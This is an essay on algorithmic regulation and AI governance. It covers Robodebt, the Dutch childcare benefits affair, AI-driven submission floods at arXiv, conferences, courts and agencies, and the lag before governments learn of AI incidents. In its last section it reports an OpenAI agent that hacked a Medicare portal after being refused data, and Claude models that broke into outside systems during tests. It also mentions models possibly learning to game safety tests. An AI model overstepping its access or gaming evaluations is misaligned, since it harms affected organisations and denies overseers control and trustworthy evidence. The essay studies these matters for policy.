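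Yeung's own concern is legitimacy. Ulbricht and Yeung observe that those who run algorithmic regulation systems often impose the rules without negotiation. They add that a state has to meet higher standards than a company because it can use force. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, asks whether relying on algorithms undermines the legitimacy of public decisions even if the data are secure and private.

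The best reply to the objection that algorithms are opaque is that officials can be opaque too. An auditor can run a program on a thousand invented cases and see when its answer changes, but nobody can test an official's prejudices this way. Outsiders can run such tests only if the government gives them access, and it has a reason to refuse. *Algorithmic Regulation* (Andrews, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017) points out that transparency can make a system easier to manipulate. O'Reilly wants governments to use data that outsiders can audit, but he accepts that card companies hide their fraud checks for this reason.

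### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed mainly because it measured the wrong thing. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but from 2015 the government looked for overpayments by spreading the person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights.

Suppose a student earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Her yearly income is A$19,500, which the software spreads evenly over the year as A$750 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$250, it calculates an overpayment of A$250 a fortnight, or A$3,250 in total. She owes nothing, because she earned all the money before she claimed benefits, but averaging ignores that timing.

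Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, often by asking employers for details. After the government automated the process in 2016, it sent up to 20,000 letters a week, and people who disputed them had to find old payslips as proof. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it.

Lawyers in the social services department had advised as early as 2014 that averaging income this way did not fit the law. From 2017, tribunal members told the government that particular debts had no legal basis. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but the government did not appeal and kept sending letters. It conceded only in November 2019, when one woman's case reached the Federal Court. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", and in 2025 the government agreed to pay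 victims a further A$475 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the worst damage came from how the government responded to possible errors. Between about 2005 and 2019, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents on childcare benefit as fraudsters. It often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small mistake. A family that had received €12,000 but could not prove it had paid €300 of its own share might have to repay the full amount, forty times the sum in doubt. In Deutsch's terms, the gain was far too high. Families lost their homes, and some lost custody of their children. The government has since recognised about 40,000 parents as victims.

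From 2013, a model trained on past cases gave applications a risk score and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for checking. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to a 2021 Amnesty International investigation, officials were not told why an application had scored highly.

A model used to select applications for checking can produce data that seem to confirm its own bias. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 applications, and 5% in each group contain mistakes. If officials check 400 applications from the first group and 100 from the second, they will find about 20 mistakes in the first and 5 in the second. A model that counts only the mistakes found will rate the first group as four times as risky and direct even more checks to it.

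Officials, not the model, decided what a parent owed, following a harsh reading of the law that the highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. Many cases began with investigations of childcare agencies, without any score from the model. Better software would have spared some families a check, but to make the repayments reasonable, the government needed to review its own rule. A lawyer in the tax authority warned in 2017 that the authority had acted wrongly, and the national ombudsman criticised it the same year. The affair brought down the government in January 2021.

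In Yeung's advisory systems, an official stands between the software and the citizen. To protect the citizen, that official therefore needs to know why the software flagged a case and have the authority to choose a milder response.

*Algorithmic regulation and the rule of law* (2018) distinguishes code-driven from data-driven regulation, and the two cases show why faults in each kind need different remedies. Robodebt used a formula that anyone could have checked by hand. The Dutch model learned patterns from data, so finding its bias required statistics on how it treated different groups.

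### Perfect rules and perfect obedience

More capable AI could avoid some of these mistakes, for example by reading a claimant's payslips instead of averaging her income. In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, Günther (2026) asks whether people should want such a system even if it worked.

Günther, a German legal philosopher, describes two ideals. In the first, rules are precise enough to give one correct answer in every situation. He takes his example from Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, who imagined "microdirectives" in 2017. A microdirective might tell a driver with twelve years' experience to stay below 51.2 miles per hour on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. The legislature would decide only that roads should be safe and traffic should flow. In the second ideal, technology makes disobedience impossible. For instance, the car could enforce the speed limit itself.

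His first warning is that the state would know everybody's directives while each citizen would know only her own, so people could no longer put themselves in one another's place. Robodebt supports him. Its victims compared letters through the #NotMyDebt campaign and saw that the same faulty average had produced their debts. If each had faced a different personal formula, they would have found it much harder to recognise a common fault.

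Günther's second warning is that people who never have to judge what a rule requires may lose the ability to judge whether the rule is right. He has no experimental evidence for this, and drivers whose cars limit their speed might still be able to argue about speed limits. Part of his argument holds without such evidence. Widespread disobedience shows a government that many people find a law unreasonable, and perfect enforcement would remove that signal. Günther accepts a device that stops drunk people from driving and thinks the use of such technology is a matter of degree.

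*Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026), a working paper from Cambridge, criticises *The Legal Singularity* (2023), in which Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie foresee a legal system that gives an instant and just answer to practically any question. As evidence that this is feasible, they cite software that predicts the outcome of one kind of American tax dispute with more than 90% accuracy. Markou replies that predicting court decisions from past ones leaves out how judges and lawyers extend old rulings to new situations and sometimes break with them.

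Markou's main argument draws on Luhmann's theory of law. When somebody steals, a court upholds the rule against theft instead of adjusting it to fit the new data. People who think the rule is wrong can use appeals, later cases and legislation to change it. In a system of continuous steering, by contrast, every disappointing result is a reason to change the settings. Markou concludes that such a system would keep the vocabulary of law but replace law with cybernetic control. Discretion would shift to the people who choose the data, the thresholds and the exceptions.

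Whether the result still counts as law depends on whether one accepts Luhmann's definition. Robodebt supports the claim about discretion, which does not rely on that definition. The decision to average incomes looked like a technical detail, but it changed what people had to prove, and Parliament never voted on it.

Markou values the slowness of law, which he calls structured friction, because it gives people time to contest a decision. He also acknowledges that courts are slow, expensive and unequal. In Australia the friction burdened the people accused of owing money, who needed months to disprove a debt that the government could claim in seconds. Friction would have protected them better if the government had needed to produce its evidence before demanding money.

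### The slower loop around the fast one

In *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, Chandel argues that because AI makes millions of decisions per second, "governance must move at machine speed too". The argument is strong where people cannot react in time, as with the circuit breakers that halt stock markets. Chandel has since clarified that the aim is not to let AI govern itself. But somebody still has to check whether the automatic controller is working properly.

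*Governance of AI and by AI* (Kleiner, 2026) describes this as two coupled feedback loops. In the inner loop, AI systems take part in decisions such as whom to investigate. In the outer loop, society oversees those systems. Kleiner proposes three principles for connecting them: authority spread among several bodies, requisite variety, and checkpoints at which people reconsider how the system works. Kleiner also predicts that political regimes will fail in different ways. Democracies recover well but have fragmented oversight, while autocracies act coherently but are brittle. Kleiner leaves these predictions for others to test. The Dutch and Australian cases fit the prediction about democracies, since courts, journalists and parliaments eventually stopped both practices, but only after years of ineffective warnings.

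When only the inner loop speeds up, more mistakes accumulate before the outer loop can correct them. Suppose an office handles 20,000 cases a year and oversight takes three years to discover that one of its rules is wrong. By then the rule has affected 60,000 cases. If software handles 20,000 cases a week, the rule affects that many in three weeks, so oversight would have to work 52 times as fast to keep the number of mistakes the same.

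A government could also automate the outer loop by having one AI system check another. That would help with faults that somebody has already defined, such as a difference in error rates between groups. But Günther points out that an AI system used to regulate AI would itself need regulating, perhaps with more AI, and so on. At some point people have to judge whether the system is doing what they want, and what they can find out about it depends largely on whoever maintains it.

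Automation thus closes the speed gap in individual decisions and moves the question of control to whoever maintains the software, which might be officials or a company that sells it and keeps its code secret. Naked Capitalism's *Algorithmic Regulation, “Code is Law,” and the Case of Ferguson* (2014) objects that people cannot appeal against closed software because they cannot look for its bugs. That is too absolute, since a court can order a government to justify a debt without reading any code, but most people never get to court. Sawaf (2026) objects more broadly in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* that every major approach to governing AI ties oversight to the organisation it is supposed to oversee. Robodebt had this weakness, because the government that wanted the money also chose the formula and could keep the tribunal's decisions from becoming public precedents by not appealing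 against them.

An outside body would be a better check if it could test the software on real cases, publish what it found and suspend the system. Governments can also limit how fast an automatic controller acts. San Francisco's parking agency could have used its sensors to change prices every minute, but it changed them about every eight weeks, by no more than 50 cents, so drivers and politicians had time to notice a bad price and complain.

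## How institutions cope with the volume and variety of AI output

San Francisco's parking agency could decide how often to change its prices, but scientific conferences, courts and public agencies have less control over their workload because other people decide how much to send them. AI has made it much easier to produce a research paper, a legal brief, a letter to an agency or a change to a computer program, but someone still has to check whether each one is any good.

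### Cheap to write, costly to check

Suppose a paper takes 200 hours to write and 6 hours to review. Few people spend 200 hours on a paper they don't take seriously, so the time required keeps most bad papers away from reviewers. This is attenuation in Ashby's sense, and it takes no work from the journal. If AI cuts the writing time to 5 hours, this filter disappears.

Hiring more reviewers would not restore the old quality. Suppose 30 good papers and 70 bad ones arrive, and reviewers accept 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad, which makes 24 good papers and 7 bad ones. If the number of bad papers rises to 270 and reviewers are no more accurate, they accept 24 good papers and 27 bad ones. To accept only 7 bad papers again, they would have to cut their acceptance rate for bad papers to 2.6% while still accepting 80% of the good ones.

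A large volume of submissions does little harm if the submissions are all alike, since an agency can answer 10,000 identical letters with one reply. But AI can word each letter differently, so somebody has to read them to find out that they all make the same point. Papers with new proofs are harder still to handle, because each proof can go wrong in its own way.

AI can also reduce the work of checking. Feige (2026) notes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that AI can improve both the speed and the quality of reviewing. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language, and a database search shows in seconds whether a cited court case exists. Checking still takes a lot of work when it requires judgement, for instance about whether a result matters, or when the reviewer can't see what happened in the laboratory.

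### Scientific papers

Many scientists post their papers on arXiv, an online repository, before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. It also received almost 9,000 support tickets in that last month, and its moderators are volunteers. Submissions to the AI conference ICLR grew from 12,000 for the 2025 edition to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027, according to *Explaining the New Policies* from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

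Organisers have tried several remedies.

| Measure | Effect on the load | Cost to honest authors |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, October 2025: review articles and position papers in computer science must pass peer review first | Fewer arrive, and journals or conferences do the checking | Long delays |
| arXiv, January 2026: a university email address is no longer enough for a newcomer to submit | Fewer arrive | Outsiders have to find an established author to endorse them |
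| IJCAI 2026, an AI conference: $100 for each paper whose authors have other submissions | Fewer arrive | Money |
| AAAI 2026, another AI conference: three times as many reviewers | Capacity rises | More unpaid reviewing |
| arXiv, October 2026: two submissions a month per submitter | Fewer arrive | Productive authors have to wait |
| STOC 2027: at most five papers per author, all public and signed, each with a video | Fewer arrive | A talk to record, and no anonymity |

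arXiv explained the first measure, set out in *Attention Authors* (2025), by saying that generative AI had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write", as 404 Media reported. The rule borrows reviewers from journals and conferences that are short of them too. Total submissions kept growing afterwards, though the rule covers too few papers for the total to show whether it worked.

The monthly cap has not brought the total down either. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October 2026, the cap's first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Nobody knows how many would have arrived without the cap, but it is easy to avoid because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. Co-authors can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) expects them to.

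One institution's defence can also add to another's workload. In its call for papers, STOC told authors to post every paper on arXiv before the 2 November deadline, which would have sent arXiv more submissions in the month its cap began. According to STOC's explanation of its policies, the organisers post the papers instead.

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's cap ties the pace of published science to the time volunteers can spare. Rejected papers count towards the limit, and nobody may have more than three submissions active at once. The cap applies regardless of quality, so it delays a prolific author's excellent third paper while letting in somebody else's worthless first one. arXiv calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its tools. Chin and colleagues observe that one group can control a situation while another has lost control of it, which fairly describes arXiv's moderators and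 prolific authors.

STOC's rules are better targeted. The organisers worried about authors who use AI to solve an important problem without understanding the solution, so they require a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. Someone who understands a proof can record the video in an afternoon, but someone who got the proof from an AI model has to learn it first. The video restores some of the effort that AI removed from writing a paper, and most of that effort falls on the people the rule is meant to deter.

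Watching every video would take the 99 members of the programme committee about seven hours each. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch, but allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. That could hurt nervous speakers and people with weak English, and unknown researchers also lose the protection of anonymity.

STOC had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. It expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, perhaps many more without new rules, and listed 1,665. That count predates the video deadline, so it does not show how many authors withdrew because they couldn't explain their papers. FOCS, a similar conference, is considering some of the same measures. In *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio ask researchers about caps, videos and AI-assisted reviewing, with answers due by 4 January 2027.

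### Finding more reviewers

AAAI coped mainly by recruiting reviewers. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that it received nearly 29,000 papers, about twice as many as the year before, and enlarged its programme committee to 28,000. The committee grew faster than submissions, but this took nearly 19,000 additional reviewers, and few fields could triple their reviewers a second time. Verma also points out that much of this unpaid work falls on early-career researchers who are already overburdened.

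Some reviewers also use AI, even when the rules forbid it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes a randomised experiment at ICML, a machine learning conference with more than 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. One group of reviewers was not allowed to use language models, and another could use them for limited help. The difference in rules had almost no effect on scores, reviewers' confidence or which papers were accepted. But in a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model, and 36.5% of those with limited permission reported a forbidden use. Because the two groups behaved more alike than the organisers intended, the experiment is better evidence of how little such rules achieve than of how AI affects reviewing.

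Another approach is to catch mistakes before papers are submitted. Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives authors private feedback from an AI model. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that at ICML, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix. Among those with experimental results, 31% said they ran new experiments because of it. These figures are self-reported, and authors who found the tool useless may have been less likely to respond. Still, the tool puts very little burden on honest authors, unlike a cap.

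Some faults should be easy to catch, such as blank results or a statement that the results are placeholders to be replaced with real measurements. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, searched ICLR submissions and arXiv papers automatically for these faults and, after checking the matches by hand, found 30 examples, 20 of them from ICLR. Shah does not claim that AI wrote these papers. The search would miss anyone who invented results and deleted the placeholder note.

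### Court filings

Courts can't cap lawsuits without denying people justice, so they have mostly relied on punishment. The French legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of cases in which a court found that someone relied on material invented by AI, usually non-existent precedents. In early 2025 he was finding about two cases a week, and by that autumn two or three a day. By the end of the year the database had passed 600 cases, counting only those that a judge noticed and wrote about.

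AI can generate a fake precedent in seconds, and the result can mislead an expert. In a California insurance dispute in 2025, retired judge Michael Wilner found a brief's authorities persuasive, looked them up to learn more, and discovered that two did not exist. He ordered the law firms responsible to pay about $31,000. In an English case that June, 18 of the 45 authorities cited in a claim against a Qatari bank were fictitious, and the High Court warned lawyers that they could face contempt proceedings.

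Fines have not stopped the growth in cases. In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, decided fines were too weak a deterrent and removed three lawyers from a case. Lawyers can lose their reputation and licence, but many of the people in Charlotin's database were representing themselves. Some could not afford a lawyer, and heavy penalties might frighten them away from court.

Some American judges require lawyers to certify that they have checked anything AI wrote. This adds a little paperwork for honest lawyers, who already had a duty to check. Automatic citation checks would be more useful, because they could catch invented cases before a judge relied on them. A person, or a very reliable AI system, would still have to read the real cases to see whether a brief misdescribes them. Courts have also made serious errors when using AI themselves. In October 2025, two federal judges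 admitted that members of their staff had used it to draft orders containing such errors.

### Public comments

American agencies usually have to invite comments on a proposed rule and respond to the significant points. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a Medicaid proposal in Idaho. They made up more than half of all the comments the government received, and volunteers who tried to tell them from human-written comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told officials which comments were his and asked them to disregard those comments.

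In 2025 the agency that regulates air pollution around Los Angeles proposed rules to discourage gas furnaces and water heaters, and received more than 20,000 emails opposing them. Its board rejected the rules that June by seven votes to five. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that a consultant had organised the emails with CiviClick, a platform that uses AI. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three knew nothing about the messages. Nobody can say whether the emails changed the vote, but the check came too late to help the board judge how much real opposition there was.

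Identity checks would make it harder to write in other people's names. They would also discourage commenters with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee who knows that her firm breaks the rules. They would not stop a real person from sending a letter that AI wrote, which is legitimate if she agrees with what it says.

Agencies can handle volume more easily than courts because they are supposed to weigh arguments, not count emails. If 20,000 emails make five different points, the agency needs five replies. Software can group the emails by argument, which is another form of attenuation, but it may put the one email with a new and important fact in a group of 4,000 that resemble it. Elected board members may also care about the number of emails, regardless of the procedure, and then a large volume can sway them even if it contains no new argument.

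### Program code

The most detailed measurements come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts) per engineer within a year. The company roughly reached that goal in the tenth month. By the end of the study period, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as created by AI.

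The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company made up the difference mostly with automated review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number of pull requests grew faster. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later 310. People commented on about 39 of the original 100 and about 65 of the later 310, so the number without a human comment rose from about 61 to about 245. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many without comment.

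So far, code quality does not seem to have suffered. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that many defects never lead to a reversal and that the reversal rate doesn't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. Developers who disclosed that AI had made their changes waited about 20% longer between the first human review and acceptance.

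Chin and colleagues argue that losing control at a lower level doesn't necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. The company fits this description because its engineers no longer examine many individual changes but can still reverse one that breaks the product. They can do so only if somebody notices the problem, and a security flaw may go unnoticed for years.

### When everyone relies on the same models

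AI review adds capacity cheaply, but if the reviewers are all alike, it adds less variety than it appears to. Suppose three reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a certain error in a proof. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If they all consult the same model and trust it, all three miss it 20% of the time.

Researchers call this dependence on one system algorithmic monoculture. In a 2021 mathematical model by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants, and each ranks them using either its own human judgement or a shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the firm that picks second gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm uses its own judgement instead, it adds new information and may spot someone the first firm wrongly passed over. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that when the algorithm is only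 slightly more accurate than people, each firm can gain by adopting it whatever the other does, although both would hire better on average if neither did. A much more accurate algorithm would outweigh this loss, so monoculture is a stronger reason for caution when the improvement in accuracy is small.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random from three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in the same year that models acting as judges favour answers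 from models similar to themselves. An AI reviewer may therefore overrate a paper that a similar model wrote. Both studies predate the models of 2026, which make fewer mistakes but could still share the ones they make.

Peer review already has some of this uniformity. Authors at STOC, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR have used Google's tool, so an error it regularly misses could get past authors at all four. Another conference, AISTATS, now gives every submission an AI-generated review that looks for factual errors. Human reviewers still read these papers, which protects against shared mistakes as long as the reviewers don't rely on similar models.

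The market for models is concentrated too. In December 2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and its figures rest partly on a survey of American firms, so they are only a rough guide. Antitrust authorities measure concentration by squaring each supplier's percentage and adding the results. These three suppliers alone bring the total to 2,770, above the 1,800 threshold for what American authorities call a highly concentrated market.

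Rival suppliers can also share a weak point. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, cut many people off from both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. A configuration file for Cloudflare's bot-detection system had grown too large for the software that read it, so a defence against automated traffic ended up blocking access to both services. A hospital that subscribed to both models as a precaution could have lost access to both at once.

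A mistake that many institutions share is harder to notice than an outage, because institutions that check their answers against each other's find that they agree. A common supplier can at least correct the mistake everywhere once somebody has found it.

People can look for shared mistakes by reading a random sample without help from AI. If an automated reviewer overlooks a kind of fault that occurs in 2% of code changes, someone who carefully reads 150 random changes has a 95% chance of finding an example. The company that He and colleagues studied handled about 7,000 pull requests a month, so this would mean reading about one in fifty. The sample would not have to grow if the volume doubled again. But it would probably miss a flaw that occurs once in 10,000 changes, and in code that runs a power station or a bank, a flaw that rare may matter more than the common ones.

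## How quickly governments learn about AI and act on it

Governments usually learn that an AI system has gone wrong only when the company running it reports the problem. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government data portal, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it until three months later.

### The Medicare breach

The agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government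 released in November.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
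| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 92 |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days. It found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past test and training runs, and then took another four weeks to send an email to an address for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia had repairs under way within three days of seeing the email. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's response.

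Albanese had been making AI policy without this information. On 15 July, 26 days after the breach, he promised an AI office in his department, according to FBC News' *'Just more bureaucracy'* (2026). The breach has since led to a taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the case for an AI safety law that the government plans to introduce in 2027.

Anthropic was also slow to find some of its own incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. Only in August, while collecting files for an outside check by METR, a nonprofit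 that evaluates AI models, did it notice that it had overlooked a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### When the reporting deadline starts

Several laws now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law of December 2025 set a 72-hour limit. The European Union's code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

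These deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so none of them would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach. A 72-hour limit would have cut the next 29 days to three, and the prime minister's office would have learned of the breach after 66 days instead of 92. To shorten the first 54 days, a law would have to require companies to search their records more often, or let someone else search them.

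A duty to report also has to cover the right incidents and get reports to the right government. California's definition of a reportable incident covers a model escaping its developer's control only if the escape causes death or injury, which probably excludes the Medicare breach. A report to California also would not by itself have informed the Australian government.

### What outside evaluators can see

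Evaluators who work inside a company could learn about problems much sooner. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the company has started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six people and that the company cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still redact confidential information.

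METR's review of 20 October predates those terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted their review but did neither. They thought Anthropic was probably right that misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than the company's safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

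METR had far more access for its next study, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the work, examined internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions and identifies which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. Readers, including governments, therefore had to take more of the findings on trust, even though the evaluators knew much more than they had in October.

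Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks this kind of trust is premature. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that a model may have learned during training to do well on the existing tests. Financial auditors can apply standards that other accountants know, but AI evaluators have to rely more on judgement, which outsiders can assess only if they see the evidence.

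Evaluators can also be late. On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### From proposal to law

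Passing a law takes much longer. The EU's AI Act is the most complete example.

| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The European Commission proposes the act | April 2021 | 0 |
| Parliament and member states agree on the main points | December 2023 | 32 |
| The act enters into force | August 2024 | 40 |
| Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, apply | February 2025 | 46 |
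| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 52 |
| The Commission can fine the makers of those models | August 2026 | 64 |

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later. Negotiators added such rules before the act passed, so the long process at least allowed them to correct the draft.

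Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were originally due in August 2026 too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards companies would need were not ready. Those dates are 80 and 88 months after the first proposal.

California was faster. Its law on advanced AI models was in force by January 2026, 23 months after the legislature took up an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed.

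Congress was still debating a federal AI law in late 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, compares one bill, the Frontier Act, with a leaked Anthropic draft that was stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz was not sure that Anthropic's version would be better than no federal law, because it would have overridden so much state law. If a federal law replaced California's reporting duty with a weaker one, the government would learn less than before.

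On 30 November 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, Dario Amodei was still proposing principles for a federal law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for compulsory risk assessments, testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, evaluators inside every leading company, a limit on how quickly companies use new models to build better ones, and further measures to control the pace of development. By then, companies including Anthropic had signed a White House accord promising to work with outside evaluators.

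### Responses that take days

Governments can act within days if they already have the necessary powers. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' personal data. Eleven days later Italy's data protection authority announced an order that OpenAI stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, until it had made changes. The authority was applying the EU's general data protection law, which was not written for chatbots and had taken more than six years to go from proposal to application.

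Messages between governments can travel faster too. After a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. If one country's AI agent accidentally got into the other's systems, its government could use the hotline to say so quickly and perhaps prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would first have to know about the accident. In the Medicare case, a direct line from OpenAI to the prime minister's office could have saved at most the last nine days, unless it had also led the company to report sooner.

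Companies can also respond quickly. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported by late September that they were slowing part of their training to improve safety after the recent incidents.

### Set beside the speed of AI development

METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, the models improve as much in 92 days, the time news of the Medicare breach took to reach the prime minister's office, as they used to in six months. For AI to change no more than it used to while a government gathers information and decides, the government would have to take half as long.

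The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica reports that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. To keep pace, a government would have to cut its response time by 9% for a speed-up of 1.1, 29% for 1.4 and 66% for 2.9. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's own range of plausible values as 1.3 to 3. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, so the pace could rise further as the models improve.

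If a harm grew in step with the models' capabilities, doubling its growth rate would halve the longest lag at which feedback could still control it. But METR didn't measure harm. It measured progress on tasks with clear answers, and it is unclear how far the result applies to messier work. Nobody has a comparable growth rate for harms such as break-ins by AI agents. The comparison is therefore good evidence that governments have less time to act than they had, but not that they have too little.

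The EU does not need a new act for every new model, so it is also misleading to compare the 52 months it took to regulate general-purpose models with the pace of AI. Once a law is in force, the relevant lag is the time from an incident to enforcement, as in the Italian case. Parts of the AI Act can also be adjusted without a new act. For example, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks, which gives its provider extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can change that number. But a rule does little if nobody tells the authorities that a company has broken it.

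### What a slowdown buys

People could slow down AI instead of speeding up governments. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to do so. They said the world did not yet have the technical tools or institutions needed, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

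Anthropic has since done so on a small scale. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The announcement came about two months after his first essay calling for a slowdown (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

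The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, points out that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. In a simplified calculation, if the new model would make research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days would set research back by about two and a half days.

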